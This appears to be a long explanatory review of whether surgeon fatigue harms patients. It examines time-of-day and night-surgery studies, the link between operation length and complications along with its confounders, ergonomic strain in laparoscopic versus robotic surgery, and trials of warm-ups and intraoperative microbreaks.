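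That pattern fits fatigue, because sewing a narrow vessel to a moving heart requires almost unbroken attention. If these surgeons also did their hardest cases first, the comparison would understate the harm from earlier work.

Dagnino and colleagues review results for other procedures, which show no clear pattern. Robotic prostate removals took less time later in the day. The first cataract operation took longer than the rest, though setting up the room could slow a first case as much as a surgeon who hasn't warmed up. Endoscopists found fewer polyps as their lists went on. Infections were more common after later operations to relieve pressure on the spinal nerves, but not after later spinal fusions. Fusions are usually longer and more demanding, so fatigue should have harmed them more.

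### Operating at night

The body clock makes surgeons least alert at night, but patients are also often sicker then, and staff are fewer and more junior. Patient Safety Solutions' *Night-Time Surgery* (2020) describes a study by Althoff and others of more than 300,000 patients, in which deaths and complications were more common after night surgery, whether or not the case was urgent. The researchers counted any operation that began between 5 p.m. and 7 a.m. as night surgery, so many of the surgeons may have been finishing a long day.

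Outcomes at different hours can differ greatly just because the patients and surgeons are different. In *Nighttime Cholecystectomies are Safe When Controlled for Individual Patient Risk Factors*, complications followed 12 percent of gallbladder removals at night and 6.1 percent during the day. The night patients had more illnesses and were more than twice as likely to be emergency cases, and residents and junior attending surgeons did 77 percent of the night operations. When the researchers compared night patients with similar daytime patients, the complication rates were about the same.

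*Does the time of day in orthopedic trauma surgery affect mortality* separates surgical complications from general ones, which depend more on the patient's health and the care on the ward. After adjustment, the odds of a general complication were 51 percent higher at night than in the morning, but surgical complications had no significant link with the hour. This suggests that the surgeon's performance was not the main problem. Complications during the operation itself may be an exception. Their odds were about twice as high at night, but the confidence interval ran from 0.91 to 5.18, which is compatible with either no effect or a serious one.

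Hip fractures allow a larger test because surgeons repair them at all hours and long delays reduce survival. In *After-hours hip fracture surgery*, Boutera, Dybvik and colleagues (2026) used a Norwegian register to study 98,607 patients aged 65 or over.

| Start of operation | Patients | Reoperation within a year | Death within 30 days | Complication during surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day (8 a.m.–4 p.m.) | 46,655 | 4.9% | 9.6% | 2.9% |
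| Evening (4–10 p.m.) | 40,916 | 5.2% | 9.2% | 2.9% |
| Night (10 p.m.–8 a.m.) | 11,036 | 6.0% | 7.8% | 2.9% |

After adjustment, the hazard of reoperation was almost identical for night and daytime operations (ratio 1.01, interval 0.92 to 1.12). At the upper limit of that interval, the reoperation rate would be about 5.5 percent at night, compared with 4.9 percent in the daytime. This is reassuring, especially because, among operations for which the register recorded the surgeon's experience, surgeons with less than three years' experience did 25 percent of those at night and 11 percent of those in the daytime.

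Deaths were 9 percent less frequent at night even after adjustment (interval 2 to 16 percent). Operating at night is unlikely to save lives in itself, and the shorter wait is unlikely to explain the difference because the adjustment allowed for it. Boutera and colleagues think hospitals postponed the frailest patients' operations until daytime, when more help was available. Only 5.7 percent of the night patients were in the two worst classes of general health, compared with 10 percent of the daytime patients, and these classes are too broad to capture much of what makes a patient frail. Selecting patients this way could hide a modest harm from fatigue. The researchers also adjusted for the length of the operation, which would remove from the estimate any harm caused by tired surgeons taking longer.

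About two-thirds of the night operations began between 10 p.m. and midnight, when the body clock still does much to keep a surgeon awake, and only about 3,900 began between midnight and 8 a.m. The result is therefore better evidence about operating at 11 p.m. than at 4 a.m.

The Norwegian study also left out total hip replacements, because the register that covers them does not record the time of surgery. A Swedish study that included them found more deaths following after-hours surgery, specifically among patients who had a total or partial hip replacement. Boutera and colleagues do not recommend night surgery as the usual approach, partly because disturbed sleep may make elderly patients delirious, but they consider it reasonable for healthier patients who would otherwise wait longer.

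### Organs that cannot wait

Selection is less of a problem with transplants, because the surgeon has to operate soon after a donated organ arrives, whatever the hour. *Impact of nighttime procedures on outcomes after liver transplantation* (Becker, Voß and colleagues, 2019) compared 154 transplants that began between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. with 196 that began between 6 p.m. and 8 a.m. After a year, 75.3 percent of the daytime patients and 76.5 percent of the night patients were alive. Just over half of each group had needed another operation.

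The livers had spent about ten hours on ice in both groups. Donors in the night group were five years older on average, which should have made the night results look worse, but fewer of the night patients had had a previous transplant. The study was small, and its unadjusted hazard ratio for death was 1.04, with an interval from 0.68 to 1.60, so it could have missed a substantial increase in risk.

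In a Berlin study of 215 kidney transplants, patients operated on at night seemed to do better, even though their new kidneys had spent longer on ice. *Analysis of the Effects of Day-Time vs. Night-Time Surgery* (Sugünes, Bichmann and colleagues, 2019) reports nine deaths within a year among the 132 patients whose operations began between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., and none among the other 83, a statistically significant difference. Seven of the nine died of bacterial infections after their new kidneys had failed and they had returned to dialysis, so the surgeon's alertness on the day of the transplant is unlikely to explain the difference.

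Sugünes and colleagues had no record of how long the surgeons had slept, and they point out that some surgeons in the daytime group who began at 8 a.m. may have been on call all night.

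## Are long operations riskier because the surgeon tires?

Complications become more common as operations get longer. Cheng, Clymer and colleagues (2018), in *Prolonged operative duration is associated with complications*, pooled 66 observational studies from many surgical specialties. Complications were about twice as likely when an operation ran past a cutoff of two hours or more. The likelihood rose 14 percent with each extra half hour, or 30 percent with an extra hour if those increases compound.

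An operation can be long for many reasons, and most of them would harm the patient even if the surgeon never tired. Surgeons do tire as the hours pass, but that alone doesn't show that fatigue causes the extra complications.

### How steep is the rise?

Much of the recent evidence comes from NSQIP, a registry run by the American College of Surgeons. Arda, Panossian and colleagues (2026), in *Quick and Short*, used it to study 264,213 emergency operations. The odds of a later infection were twice as high when the operation took more than two hours (odds ratio 1.99, interval 1.91 to 2.08). Moiz, Taghlabi and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of an Operative Time Threshold for Substantially Increased Postoperative Complications*, studied 66,898 spinal operations and found that those lasting 215 minutes or more had 3.5 times the odds of a complication. They chose 215 minutes because it best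 separated the patients who had complications from those who did not, which doesn't mean the risk jumps at that point.

Other studies estimate how risk changes with each added stretch of time. *Impact of Operating Room Efficiencies on Patient Outcomes* (2025) reports that in coronary bypass surgery, every extra 15 minutes raised the odds of death by 9 percent and of any complication by 3 percent. Breast reduction is a partial exception. In *Time well spent* (2026), Knoedler, Falkner and colleagues analyzed 45,143 of these operations and found that longer procedures had more medical complications but fewer surgical ones, most of which were superficial wound infections.

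The table converts these results to the same units, assuming that the increases compound.

| Source | Outcome | Change per half hour | Change per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, many specialties | Any complication | +14% | +30% |
| *Impact of Operating Room Efficiencies*, coronary bypass | Any complication | +6% | +13% |
| *Impact of Operating Room Efficiencies*, coronary bypass | Death | +19% | +41% |
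| Knoedler and colleagues, breast reduction | Surgical complication | −9% | −17% |
| Knoedler and colleagues, breast reduction | Medical complication | +9% | +19% |

The breast-reduction result is hard to explain by fatigue, because a tiring surgeon would be expected to leave worse wounds. Perhaps the slower surgeons stitched more carefully, while the longer anesthesia harmed patients in other ways. Not every study finds that complications rise with the length of the operation. In *Routinely available perioperative variables and EHR-captured postoperative adverse-event indicators* (2026), time in the operating room did not independently predict complications after abdominal surgery.

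### What else makes a long operation dangerous

Some of the harm probably comes from time itself. *Impact of operation duration on short-term and long-term prognosis*, a study of colorectal cancer surgery, lists several possible reasons. An open wound is exposed to microbes for longer while the antibiotic given beforehand wears off. Blood flows slowly in a motionless patient, so clots can form. The study also lists fatigue in the surgical team, but bringing in a rested team would not remove the other risks.

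Patients who need long operations also differ from those who need short ones. In *Impact of Body Mass Index on Perioperative Outcomes in Robotic-Assisted Total Hysterectomy* (2026), the operation averaged 136 minutes in women of normal weight and 174 in women with obesity. Extra fat makes it harder to see and reach the uterus, and obesity makes wound infections more likely, whatever the surgeon does.

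Less skilled surgeons may be both slower and more prone to error. To account for this, Rottenstreich, Sela and colleagues (2018), in *Prolonged operative time of repeat cesarean is a risk marker*, counted a repeat cesarean as prolonged only if it took longer than 90 percent of the same surgeon's other cases. Prolonged operations still had more complications, which can't be explained by some surgeons being slower in general. Scar tissue from earlier cesareans can explain it, since a surgeon's slowest cases are likely to be the ones with the worst scarring.

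A slower operation can also turn out as well as a faster one. Goto, Katsuragawa and Miyamoto (2020), in *Outcomes and component-positioning in total knee arthroplasty*, studied 19 patients who had one knee replaced by a supervisor and the other by a trainee. The trainees took 124 minutes on average and the supervisor 93, but the knees bent equally far afterwards. The supervisor had operated on the worse knee in each patient, so the comparison favors the trainees.

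Differences between operations in Arda's data suggest that difficulty matters. The odds of infection were about twice as high when an appendectomy ran past two hours (odds ratio 2.06), but only 1.45 times as high when an exploratory laparotomy did, in which the surgeon opens the abdomen to find the problem. A surgeon should be about equally tired two hours into either operation. But two hours is unusually long for an appendectomy and often means that the appendix has burst or is hard to reach, whereas many laparotomies take that long without anything going wrong.

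In *A pre-specified surgical-complexity index is associated with a graded increase*, Hoskins, Gusho and colleagues (2026) measured difficulty separately from operating time in 2,920 knee replacements. They counted how many of five features each knee had, all of which a surgeon can know about in advance. These included an old implant, a deformity from an earlier fracture, and the need for a more heavily anchored artificial joint. Within five years, 1.5 percent of knees with none or one of these features needed another operation for infection, compared with 5.9 percent of those with two or more. Difficult knees took longer, but adjusting for operating time hardly changed the link between difficulty and infection. The researchers estimated that only 5 percent of difficulty's effect on infection was due to longer operating time.

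Operating time had no clear link with infection in that study, but 51 infections are too few to give more than weak evidence. The confidence interval runs from a 26 percent drop to a 56 percent rise in infection per half hour, which easily includes Cheng's 14 percent. Hoskins and colleagues cite a larger study by Namba and others, of 56,216 knee replacements, in which longer operations had more infections in the raw figures, but operating time was no longer in the final model after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

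### How difficulty alone could double the risk

In the hypothetical hospital below, fatigue does no harm. Easy operations have a 5 percent complication rate and hard ones a 15 percent rate, however long they last, but hard operations tend to take longer.

| | Under 3 hours | Complications | 3 hours or more | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy operations | 720 | 36 (5%) | 80 | 4 (5%) |
| Hard operations | 40 | 6 (15%) | 160 | 24 (15%) |
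| All operations | 760 | 42 (5.5%) | 240 | 28 (11.7%) |

Long operations have twice the complication rate of short ones because two-thirds of long operations are hard, compared with only one in 19 short ones. Cheng and colleagues found a similar ratio of complication rates.

Adjusting for difficulty would remove the gap, but registries seldom record difficulty. Arda and colleagues adjusted for age, other illnesses and whether the operation was open or keyhole, but none of these measures how firmly a patient's bowel was stuck to the abdominal wall. Suppose the hypothetical hospital's records list half of the hard operations as easy. The "easy" group then contains 740 short operations with 39 complications (5.3 percent) and 160 long ones with 16 (10 percent). Long operations would then seem almost twice as dangerous, even after adjustment.

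*Clinical and injury-related factors associated with specific postoperative complications* (2026) compared patients with broken wrists who were matched on their recorded characteristics, and still found more complications after operations longer than 90 minutes. The researchers think unrecorded difficulty, such as damage to the soft tissue, may account for much of the link between length and complications. They warn against rushing an operation to shorten it.

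### Complications that make operations longer

Complications can also make operations longer. Suppose a surgeon accidentally cuts the bowel 30 minutes into an operation that would have lasted 110 minutes, and spends 40 minutes repairing it. The hospital records a 150-minute operation with a complication, and anyone reading that record might suspect fatigue, even though the surgeon made the mistake early in the operation.

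In the hysterectomy study, operations with a complication lasted a median of 160 minutes, compared with 120 minutes for those without one. The researchers say they cannot tell whether the complications made the operations longer or resulted from their length. Stopping a hemorrhage takes time, but a longer operation also means the patient spends more time tilted steeply head down with gas inflating the abdomen, which may do harm.

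Moiz and colleagues counted bleeding that required a transfusion as a complication, so some of their 3.5-fold difference probably comes from operations that ran long because the patient bled. An infection that starts days later can't lengthen the operation, but a hole in the bowel can both lengthen the operation and cause an infection by contaminating the wound.

*Intraoperative complexity markers are associated with morbidity but not mortality* (2026) treats a long operation as one sign of a difficult one, along with heavy blood loss and accidental injury. After emergency abdominal operations that lasted more than two and a half hours, patients had 68 percent higher odds of needing another operation but were not significantly more likely to die. One possible reason is that surgeons sometimes stop early when a patient is too unstable to continue, so some of the sickest patients have short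 operations.

### Comparing early and late in the same case

To isolate the effect of fatigue, researchers need to know when in an operation each error happened. Video can show this, and some hospitals have recorders that synchronize video with sound and the patient's vital signs. Researchers could also use a surgical robot's movement records to compare a surgeon's first knots with the last ones in the same operation. Very few studies have made such comparisons in real operations, and none of the studies described here tracks a surgeon's errors or movements hour by hour through a long operation.

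It is hard to tell whether tiredness causes errors late in an operation, partly because the steps come in a fixed order and differ in difficulty. In *Surgical experience and identification of errors in laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, eight surgeons and trainees reviewed nine videos of gallbladder removal and marked 550 errors. Of these, 282 occurred while the operating surgeon was exposing the duct and artery that supply the gallbladder, and 117 occurred during a later step, freeing the gallbladder from the liver. Looking only at when the errors occurred would make surgeons appear to improve during the operation. The same approach might make them appear to deteriorate in pancreatic surgery, where the delicate joins come hours into the case.

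The reviewers' grade for gallbladder inflammation accounted for 58 percent of the variation in error counts, and operating time accounted for 28 percent. This again suggests that difficulty matters, though nine videos are too few to show much about gallbladder surgery in general. The reviewers also disagreed widely, with individual totals ranging from 15 to 63 for the step with the most errors. A study of fatigue would therefore need several reviewers who did not know when in the operation each clip was recorded.

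Skill ratings that cover a whole operation don't show whether the surgeon's performance declined during it. *Manual Video-Based Skill Assessment Does Not Predict Postoperative Outcomes* (2026) compares complex robotic operations on the upper digestive tract, liver and pancreas that lasted at least 270 minutes with shorter ones. Raters gave surgeons slightly lower skill scores in the long operations (19.7 against 20.2), and 70 percent of patients had a complication after them, compared with 33 percent after the shorter ones. The surgeons may have tired, but they may also have been less skilled from the start or had harder cases.

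### The second knee

A better comparison would have the same surgeon repeat the same steps on the same patient at different times. Surgeons come close to this when they replace both knees in one session. *Component Alignment in Simultaneous Bilateral versus Unilateral Total Knee Arthroplasty* (Qadir, Shah and colleagues, 2019) describes a study by Seo and others in which the leg was more than three degrees out of line after 16.2 percent of second knee replacements and 9.0 percent of first ones. The second knees also bled more and took three minutes longer to replace.

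Fatigue could explain these differences, but so could a lack of space, because the surgeon started on the second knee while another team was still closing the first. The surgeon placed the artificial parts with about the same accuracy in both knees.

Qadir and colleagues studied 274 patients whose surgeon finished and dressed the first knee before starting the second. The part fixed to the shinbone was misaligned in 14.3 percent of first knees and 12.1 percent of second knees, so there was no sign of deterioration. The thighbone figures are much less useful because the study counted any angle more than three degrees from 90 as an error, even though the surgeon used a guide set at five degrees and the average angle was 95 degrees. About two-thirds of both first and second knees were counted as errors.

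Follett, Arora and colleagues added a comparison group of patients whose two knees were replaced in separate operations (*Staging Bilateral Total Knee Arthroplasties Reduces Alignment Outliers*, 2022). The figures are the share of knees more than three degrees out of alignment.

| | First knee | Second knee |
|---|---|---|
| Both knees in one session | 45% | 49% |
| Separate operations | 54% | 28% |

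The second knees differed significantly between the groups (odds ratio 2.54, interval 1.31 to 4.94), mostly because the second knee turned out much better than the first when the operations were separate. When both knees were done together, the second was hardly worse than the first, so the difference between the groups isn't clear evidence of fatigue. Between separate operations, the surgeon can look at X-rays of the first knee and correct the plan for the second, which isn't possible in a combined session. Fatigue might have canceled out some benefit from practice in the combined sessions, but the study can't separate the two effects.

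Knee replacement is also a weak test of endurance. In Seo's study, each knee took about an hour, so the surgeon finished during the second hour.

### Four hours on a simulator

The clearest evidence of decline over several hours comes from an experiment described in *Cognitive ergonomics and robotic surgery* (Wong and Crowe, 2024). Fifteen surgeons worked on a robotic simulator for four hours. Their performance was significantly worse after two hours and kept declining until they stopped. Each test used the same exercises, so harder anatomy can't explain the drop, and practice should have improved their scores.

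Boredom may explain some of the decline. Four hours of exercises with nothing at stake could wear down a surgeon's motivation faster than an operation would, and operations include changes of task and pauses that may restore attention. The experiment also had no comparison group that rested between tests. It supports the idea that surgeons' performance can decline within a few hours, but it does not estimate how many complications that decline would cause.

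Wong and Crowe also repeat a common claim that fatigue typically sets in as an operation approaches four hours, but neither the simulator scores nor Cheng's results support a four-hour limit. The simulator scores had fallen well before then, and the doubling of complications that Cheng reported appears at cutoffs as low as two hours, where the operation's difficulty explains it at least as well as fatigue does.

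## How does operating strain the body, and do breaks help?

Hours of operating tire a surgeon's muscles as well as their attention. Krämer, Neis and colleagues (2022), in *Save our surgeons (SOS)*, cite estimates that 60 percent of surgeons have neck pain in a given year, 52 percent shoulder pain and 49 percent back pain. Muscular fatigue could harm patients if it makes the surgeon's hands less steady or if pain distracts them. It should be easier to relieve than tiredness from a lost night's sleep, since a surgeon can change position, stretch or stop for a few minutes.

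### Open, keyhole and robotic surgery

In open surgery, the surgeon stands and looks down into the wound. *Evidence-based ergonomic parameters for safer surgical practice* explains that once the head moves in front of the trunk, muscles in the neck and upper shoulders must pull constantly to hold it up. Meltzer, Hallbeck and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Ergonomic Risk in Operating Surgeons by Using Wearable Technology*, put motion sensors on 53 surgeons during 115 operations. The surgeons spent 65 percent of the time with their necks in positions that workplace research has linked to pain or injury. Their torsos were in such positions 30 percent of the time, and their shoulders 11 percent. Neck positions were much worse in open than in laparoscopic surgery. Surgeons who wore magnifying glasses spent 85 percent of the time in risky neck positions, compared with 58 percent for those who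 didn't.

Laparoscopic surgeons look at a screen, so they can keep their heads up, but their arms do more work. The long instruments pivot where they enter the abdomen, and the surgeon often has to hold an elbow out to the side to reach the right angle. *A systematic review of ergonomic and muscular strain in surgeons* (Cooper, Lau and Mohan, 2025) describes one study in which surgeons held the dominant arm away from the body for long periods while standing unevenly, with one foot on a pedal. Instrument handles also tend to come in one size, whatever the size of the surgeon's hand.

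The surgeon sits at a robotic console with both forearms on a rest and works the controls with the fingers. *Evaluation of ergonomics using the DEXTER® Robotic Surgery System* distinguishes closed consoles, where the surgeon's head stays in a fixed viewer, from open ones, where the surgeon watches a separate monitor and can see the room. The same study says manufacturers often advertise open consoles as better for the body without scientific evidence. The assistant beside the patient has to work around the robot's arms. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* reports that up to 73 percent of these assistants describe their working conditions as uncomfortable.

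Operating also strains the eyes. De Pastena, Paiella and colleagues (2025), in *Minimally invasive Distal Pancreatectomy eRgonOMic analysis*, found more visual strain after laparoscopic than after robotic pancreas surgery, though they describe it only in words such as "high" and "moderate". The robot's viewer shows depth without special glasses, but it does not eliminate eye strain. *Correlation Study and Predictive Modelling of Ergonomic Parameters in Robotic-Assisted Laparoscopic Surgery* cites surveys in which 56 percent of regular robotic surgeons had physical symptoms, mainly stiff necks and tired fingers and eyes.

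### How researchers measure strain

Electromyography (EMG) records a muscle's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Researchers first ask the surgeon to tense the muscle as hard as possible, then express its activity during the operation as a percentage of that maximum. The median shows the typical load, and the 10th percentile shows the static load, which the muscle exceeds 90 percent of the time. A muscle with a static load of 5 percent gets almost no rest, even if it never works hard. EMG measures how active a muscle is, not how tired or painful it is.

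Posture sensors measure how far the head, trunk and arms tilt from an upright reference position. Some researchers convert the angles into a score called RULA (rapid upper limb assessment), which runs from 1 for an acceptable posture to 7 for one that needs changing immediately.

Most studies measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. A version for surgeons, SURG-TLX, replaces the last three with task complexity, situational stress and distractions. Moore, Wilson and colleagues (2015) describe how to score it in *Surgeons' display reduced mental effort and workload*. The surgeon compares every pair of dimensions, 15 in all, and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A dimension's weight is the number of times it is picked. The surgeon also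 rates each dimension on a 20-point scale, and each dimension's score is its weight times its rating. The figures below are made up.

| Dimension | Weight | Rating | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | 5 | 12 | 60 |
| Mental demands | 4 | 15 | 60 |
| Physical demands | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Situational stress | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Time pressure | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Distractions | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | | 171 |

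This surgeon found the operation quite distracting, but distractions add nothing to the total because the surgeon never chose them in a comparison. Moore and colleagues give the highest possible total as 600, but the weights always add up to 15, so the total cannot exceed 300.

Surgeons can also misread a questionnaire. On the NASA-TLX performance scale, 0 means perfect and 20 means failure. The surgeons in Krämer's study gave themselves a median of 18 for both laparoscopic and robotic surgery, but they rated the precision of their work at about 90 out of 100, so they probably read the scale backwards.

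### Does the console spare the surgeon?

Three studies of real operations show how much the results vary. Krämer and colleagues recorded five surgeons during 40 hysterectomies, half of them robotic. In *Ergonomic strain of robotic-assisted versus laparoscopic inguinal hernia repair (ESRALI)* (Valorenzos, Nielsen and colleagues, 2025), four surgeons each did two robotic and two laparoscopic hernia repairs. De Pastena and colleagues studied two surgeons during 20 operations to remove part of the pancreas.

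| Study | Measure | Laparoscopy | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krämer and colleagues | Right upper shoulder muscle, median activity | 10.7% | 4.4% |
| | Neck bent forward | −2.5° | 12° |
| | Trunk bent forward | 5.5° | 14° |
| | Mental demand (0–20) | 10 | 14 |
| Valorenzos and colleagues | Right upper shoulder muscle, mean of median activity | 5.4% | 9.6% |
| | Left lower back muscle, static load | 4.1% | 7.0% |
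| | Physical exertion after operating (0–10) | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| De Pastena and colleagues | Overall workload (0–100) | 50.7 | 35.3 |
| | Mental demand (0–20) | 12.1 | 9.5 |

Surgeons felt that the robot was physically easier, but studies disagree about the strain on the trapezius, the upper shoulder muscle. It worked less than half as hard with the robot in one study and nearly twice as hard in another. Armrests may explain the difference. Valorenzos and colleagues note that many surgeons don't set them at the right height, which leaves the shoulders holding up the arms.

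The shoulder and back differences could also be due to chance. The hernia study compared eight muscles at three levels of activity, for a total of 24 comparisons, as in the Dresden simulator trial. Both differences had a *p*-value of 0.016, well above the strict threshold of 0.002, and were based on only eight operations with each technique. Overall posture scores were the same for the robot and laparoscopy.

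The hysterectomy study has stronger evidence that working at the console relieves the shoulder. The right trapezius had a median static load of 5.3 percent of its maximum during laparoscopy, compared with 0.5 percent at the console. The surgeons bent their necks and trunks further forward at the console, but mostly stayed within the 20-degree limit in German workplace guidance.

The surgeons inevitably knew which technique they were using, so their ratings may reflect their opinion of the robot. The surgeons in the hysterectomy and pancreas studies also co-wrote the papers.

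Cooper and colleagues found the same disagreement across 16 studies. Of the six that used EMG, one found 33 to 61 percent less static load in the neck and shoulders with the robot but more work for the lower back. Another found more activity in the shoulder and one of the forearm muscles. Of the 508 surgeons in the review, 403 only answered surveys, and the six EMG studies included just 49 in total.

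In *RoLaCaRT-1*, a small randomized trial of robotic and laparoscopic surgery in 27 patients with colon cancer, surgeons rated physical demand 28 points lower with the robot (interval 12 to 43). Mental demand did not differ. Overall workload was 31 with the robot and 47 with laparoscopy, but this difference could be due to chance. *Short-term outcomes of robotic versus laparoscopic TAPP for inguinal hernia repair* pooled two studies with 966 hernia repairs and also found lower physical demand with the robot, but no clear difference in mental demand or overall workload.

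The evidence on mental demand is mixed. In the hysterectomy study, mental demand was higher with the robot, perhaps because some of the surgeons were still learning to use it. The surgeons in that study had a median of 19 years' experience with laparoscopy, but needed to have done only ten robotic operations to take part. In the pancreas study, where both surgeons were experts in both techniques, mental demand was lower with the robot. *Robotic intracorporeal anastomosis enhances technical precision while reducing surgeon cognitive load* also reports lower mental workload when experienced surgeons used a robot to join the stomach to the bowel, especially in difficult cases. But *Redefining surgical ergonomics*, a review of urology, includes one study in which the robot had the lowest physical demand and the highest overall workload of four techniques.

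Intuitive Surgical, which makes the da Vinci robot, funded the study by Moore and colleagues but had no part in designing it or analyzing its results. The 32 surgeons moved foam balls and threaded a rope, and reported less workload with the robot than with laparoscopy, although most had far more experience with laparoscopy. These short tasks show how easy the controls are to use, but not how several hours at a console affect a surgeon's neck or concentration. The hysterectomies lasted only about an hour. The pancreas operations took nearly four hours, but the researchers did not report how the strain changed from hour to hour.

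### Ten minutes of warm-up

Surgeons' first operations of the day tend to have worse outcomes, which some researchers blame on a lack of warm-up. *The Effect of a Physical and Psychological Warm-Up* (Shugaba, Tod and colleagues, 2026) tested two warm-ups on ten attending surgeons in northern England. Each surgeon did three robotic operations in random order, one after their usual routine, one after ten minutes of practice tasks on the robot's simulator, and one after ten minutes of guided mental rehearsal.

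After the simulator practice, two of the eight muscles measured, the right trapezius and the right deltoid (which lifts the arm), were *more* active during the operation. The mental rehearsal did not change muscle activity, and neither warm-up changed the brain rhythm that the researchers used as a sign of attention.

Shugaba and colleagues suggest that the muscles were better prepared, but acknowledge that the surgeons may have been working harder. At one point they call the result a reduction in physical demand, which is the opposite of what they measured. The trapezius result barely reached significance (*p* = 0.049), and each surgeon's three operations were on different patients. The trial, which had no outside funding, did not measure speed, errors or complications, so it cannot show whether warming up makes a surgeon operate better.

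### Five minutes off in every thirty

In the most detailed trial of breaks, Engelmann and others (2011) randomized 51 long laparoscopic operations on children at Hannover Medical School in Germany. In about half, the surgeon stopped for five minutes after every 25 minutes of work, and in the rest, the surgeon worked straight through. During each break, the team also released the gas that inflates the child's abdomen to make room for the instruments. Seven experienced surgeons took part, but one did almost half the operations.

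The researchers collected saliva through a straw behind the surgeon's mask and measured cortisol. From about an hour into the operation, average cortisol was 18 percent lower with breaks than without them. The trial's summary incorrectly gives the reduction as 22 percent, which is how much higher cortisol was without breaks.

Before and after each operation, the surgeons also took a three-minute concentration test in which they marked certain letters among similar ones. Their scores fell after operations without breaks but held steady after operations with them. Errors on the test increased about four times as much without breaks, a difference that just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.052). Self-rated fatigue rose by 28 percent without breaks and 15 percent with them, and surgeons had much less muscle pain when they took breaks.

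The researchers counted 91 "events" during operations without breaks and 64 during operations with them. An event required both a problem, such as bleeding or trouble tying a knot, and a jump in the surgeon's heart rate. The lower count may not mean that surgery was safer, because a calmer surgeon could have had just as many problems but fewer events.

Adjusted for the type of procedure, operations took an average of 176 minutes with breaks and 180 without. Breaks would have taken about 25 minutes of an operation that long, so the surgeons seem to have done in 150 minutes what otherwise took 180. They may have worked faster when rested, or planned the next step during the pause. But durations varied so much that the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 31 minutes shorter with breaks to 23 minutes longer. Breaks could therefore still lengthen an operation by nearly as much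 time as they take.

Each group had two complications after surgery and two conversions to open surgery, so the trial provides little evidence about patient safety. *Work Breaks during Minimally Invasive Surgery in Children* (2012) reports that the children's circulation, blood gases and temperature were similar overall with and without breaks. Babies under one year old produced more than twice as much urine when the surgeon took breaks, and in long operations their hearts pumped more blood. These benefits probably came from releasing the gas, which presses on the kidneys and blood vessels, rather than from the surgeon's rest.

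### Shorter breaks

Few surgeons would agree to stop for ten minutes in every hour, so most later studies tested microbreaks of two minutes or less. Dorion and Darveau (2013) had 16 surgeons stop every 20 minutes, when an alarm sounded, to stretch their necks and shoulders for 20 seconds. After operating, the surgeons cut along a star-shaped track with scissors and held a 2.5-kilogram weight at arm's length for as long as they could. With breaks, they cut more accurately, held the weight longer and had less discomfort. The cutting test measured errors directly, but not errors made during surgery, and the study did not measure hormones or patient outcomes.

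Park and others (2017) tried 90-second breaks with targeted stretches at several hospitals. *Enhancing Cognitive Ergonomics in Robotic Surgery* reports that surgeons had less pain and better mental focus, and that operations took no longer. Hallbeck and others (2017) used similar breaks of up to two minutes, every 20 to 40 minutes, when it suited the operation. According to *Interventions to improve ergonomics in the operating theatre*, surgeons exercised their neck, back, shoulders, hands and legs without leaving the sterile area. Discomfort also fell in this study, and operating time did not increase.

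In both studies, surgeons rated their own focus, and neither study measured patient outcomes. *Enhancing Cognitive Ergonomics* gives ratings that seem to come from Hallbeck's study, in which 88 percent of surgeons said their focus had improved or stayed the same. That figure would be high even if the breaks did nothing, because it includes everyone who noticed no change. The share who wanted to continue the breaks, 87 percent, is a more useful sign.

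In *Impact of Intraoperative Ergonomic Microbreaks on Surgeons' Well‐Being and Performance*, Heierli, Grass and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten trials with 284 participants, including all of the above. A second search in May 2026 found no new trials that qualified. Six of the ten found at least one benefit. Discomfort or workload improved in five of the eight trials that measured either, but accuracy improved in only one of the three that measured it. Breaks did not lengthen operations in any of the five trials that timed them. But three of those five, including Park's and Hallbeck's, did not match the operations they compared, so easier cases in the break group could have hidden any delay. The reviewers judged 16 of the 26 outcomes they assessed to be at high or serious risk of bias. None of the trials was designed to show whether breaks prevent complications.

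Four trials found no benefit. Kromberg and others tested breaks during appendectomies, and Komorowski and others during other short keyhole procedures, when surgeons probably had little fatigue to relieve. The other two are separate papers on one laboratory experiment, in which surgeons took breaks of two and a half minutes after every half hour of simulated work. *Intraoperative active and passive breaks during minimally invasive surgery* found only a slight tendency toward less shoulder fatigue. *Influence of Intraoperative Active and Passive Breaks in Simulated Minimally Invasive Procedures* found no improvement in discomfort or performance. Counting the experiment once would give six positive trials out of nine.

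Breaks should help more in longer operations. *Addressing mental and physical fatigue in major abdominal surgery* reports on 41 operations in Basingstoke, England, that lasted a median of seven hours. The team did the first 20 as usual and the next 21 with breaks for stretching and drinking. Staff rated mental demand at 4.5 without breaks and 3.9 with them, and physical demand at 4.8 without and 3.9 with. Operating time was similar. But the study was not randomized, and the largest drop was in task complexity, from 5.4 to 4.4. Breaks don't make an operation less complex, so either the later operations were easier or staff gave more favorable ratings overall.

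Nobody has established the best schedule for breaks. Heierli and colleagues propose two minutes of stretching every hour as a standard for future trials. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* recommends mandatory breaks in operations that need more than three hours at the console, but none of the trials above compared different thresholds.

### Does a pause break the surgeon's concentration?

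Surgeons may object that stopping makes them lose their place, or that they concentrate best when they keep going, and their own reports give this some support. When the Hannover researchers asked whether any break had been particularly welcome or extremely disturbing, "disturbing" scored higher (6.4 against 5.1 out of ten), though the difference could be due to chance. Surgeons who thought of themselves as fast also wanted shorter breaks. In ratings that seem to be from Hallbeck's study, 73 percent reported no distraction, so about a quarter may have had some.

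Breaks seem to disrupt the operation only mildly when they are short and the surgeon has some say over the timing. In another trial in Heierli's review, surgical trainees rated microbreaks a median of 2 out of 10 for disruption and 2.5 for distraction. In Hannover, concentration held up better with breaks than without, but the test came after the operation, so it could not detect a brief loss of focus just after each pause.

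A fixed alarm is a poor way to time breaks, since it could sound while an artery is clamped or a vessel is bleeding. Stopping between steps and saying aloud what comes next would make more sense. The Hannover surgeons found that breaks led the team to discuss problems openly instead of relying on unspoken understanding. Heierli and colleagues also cite evidence that short team briefings during an operation improve patients' outcomes, though a briefing is not a rest and may help for other reasons.

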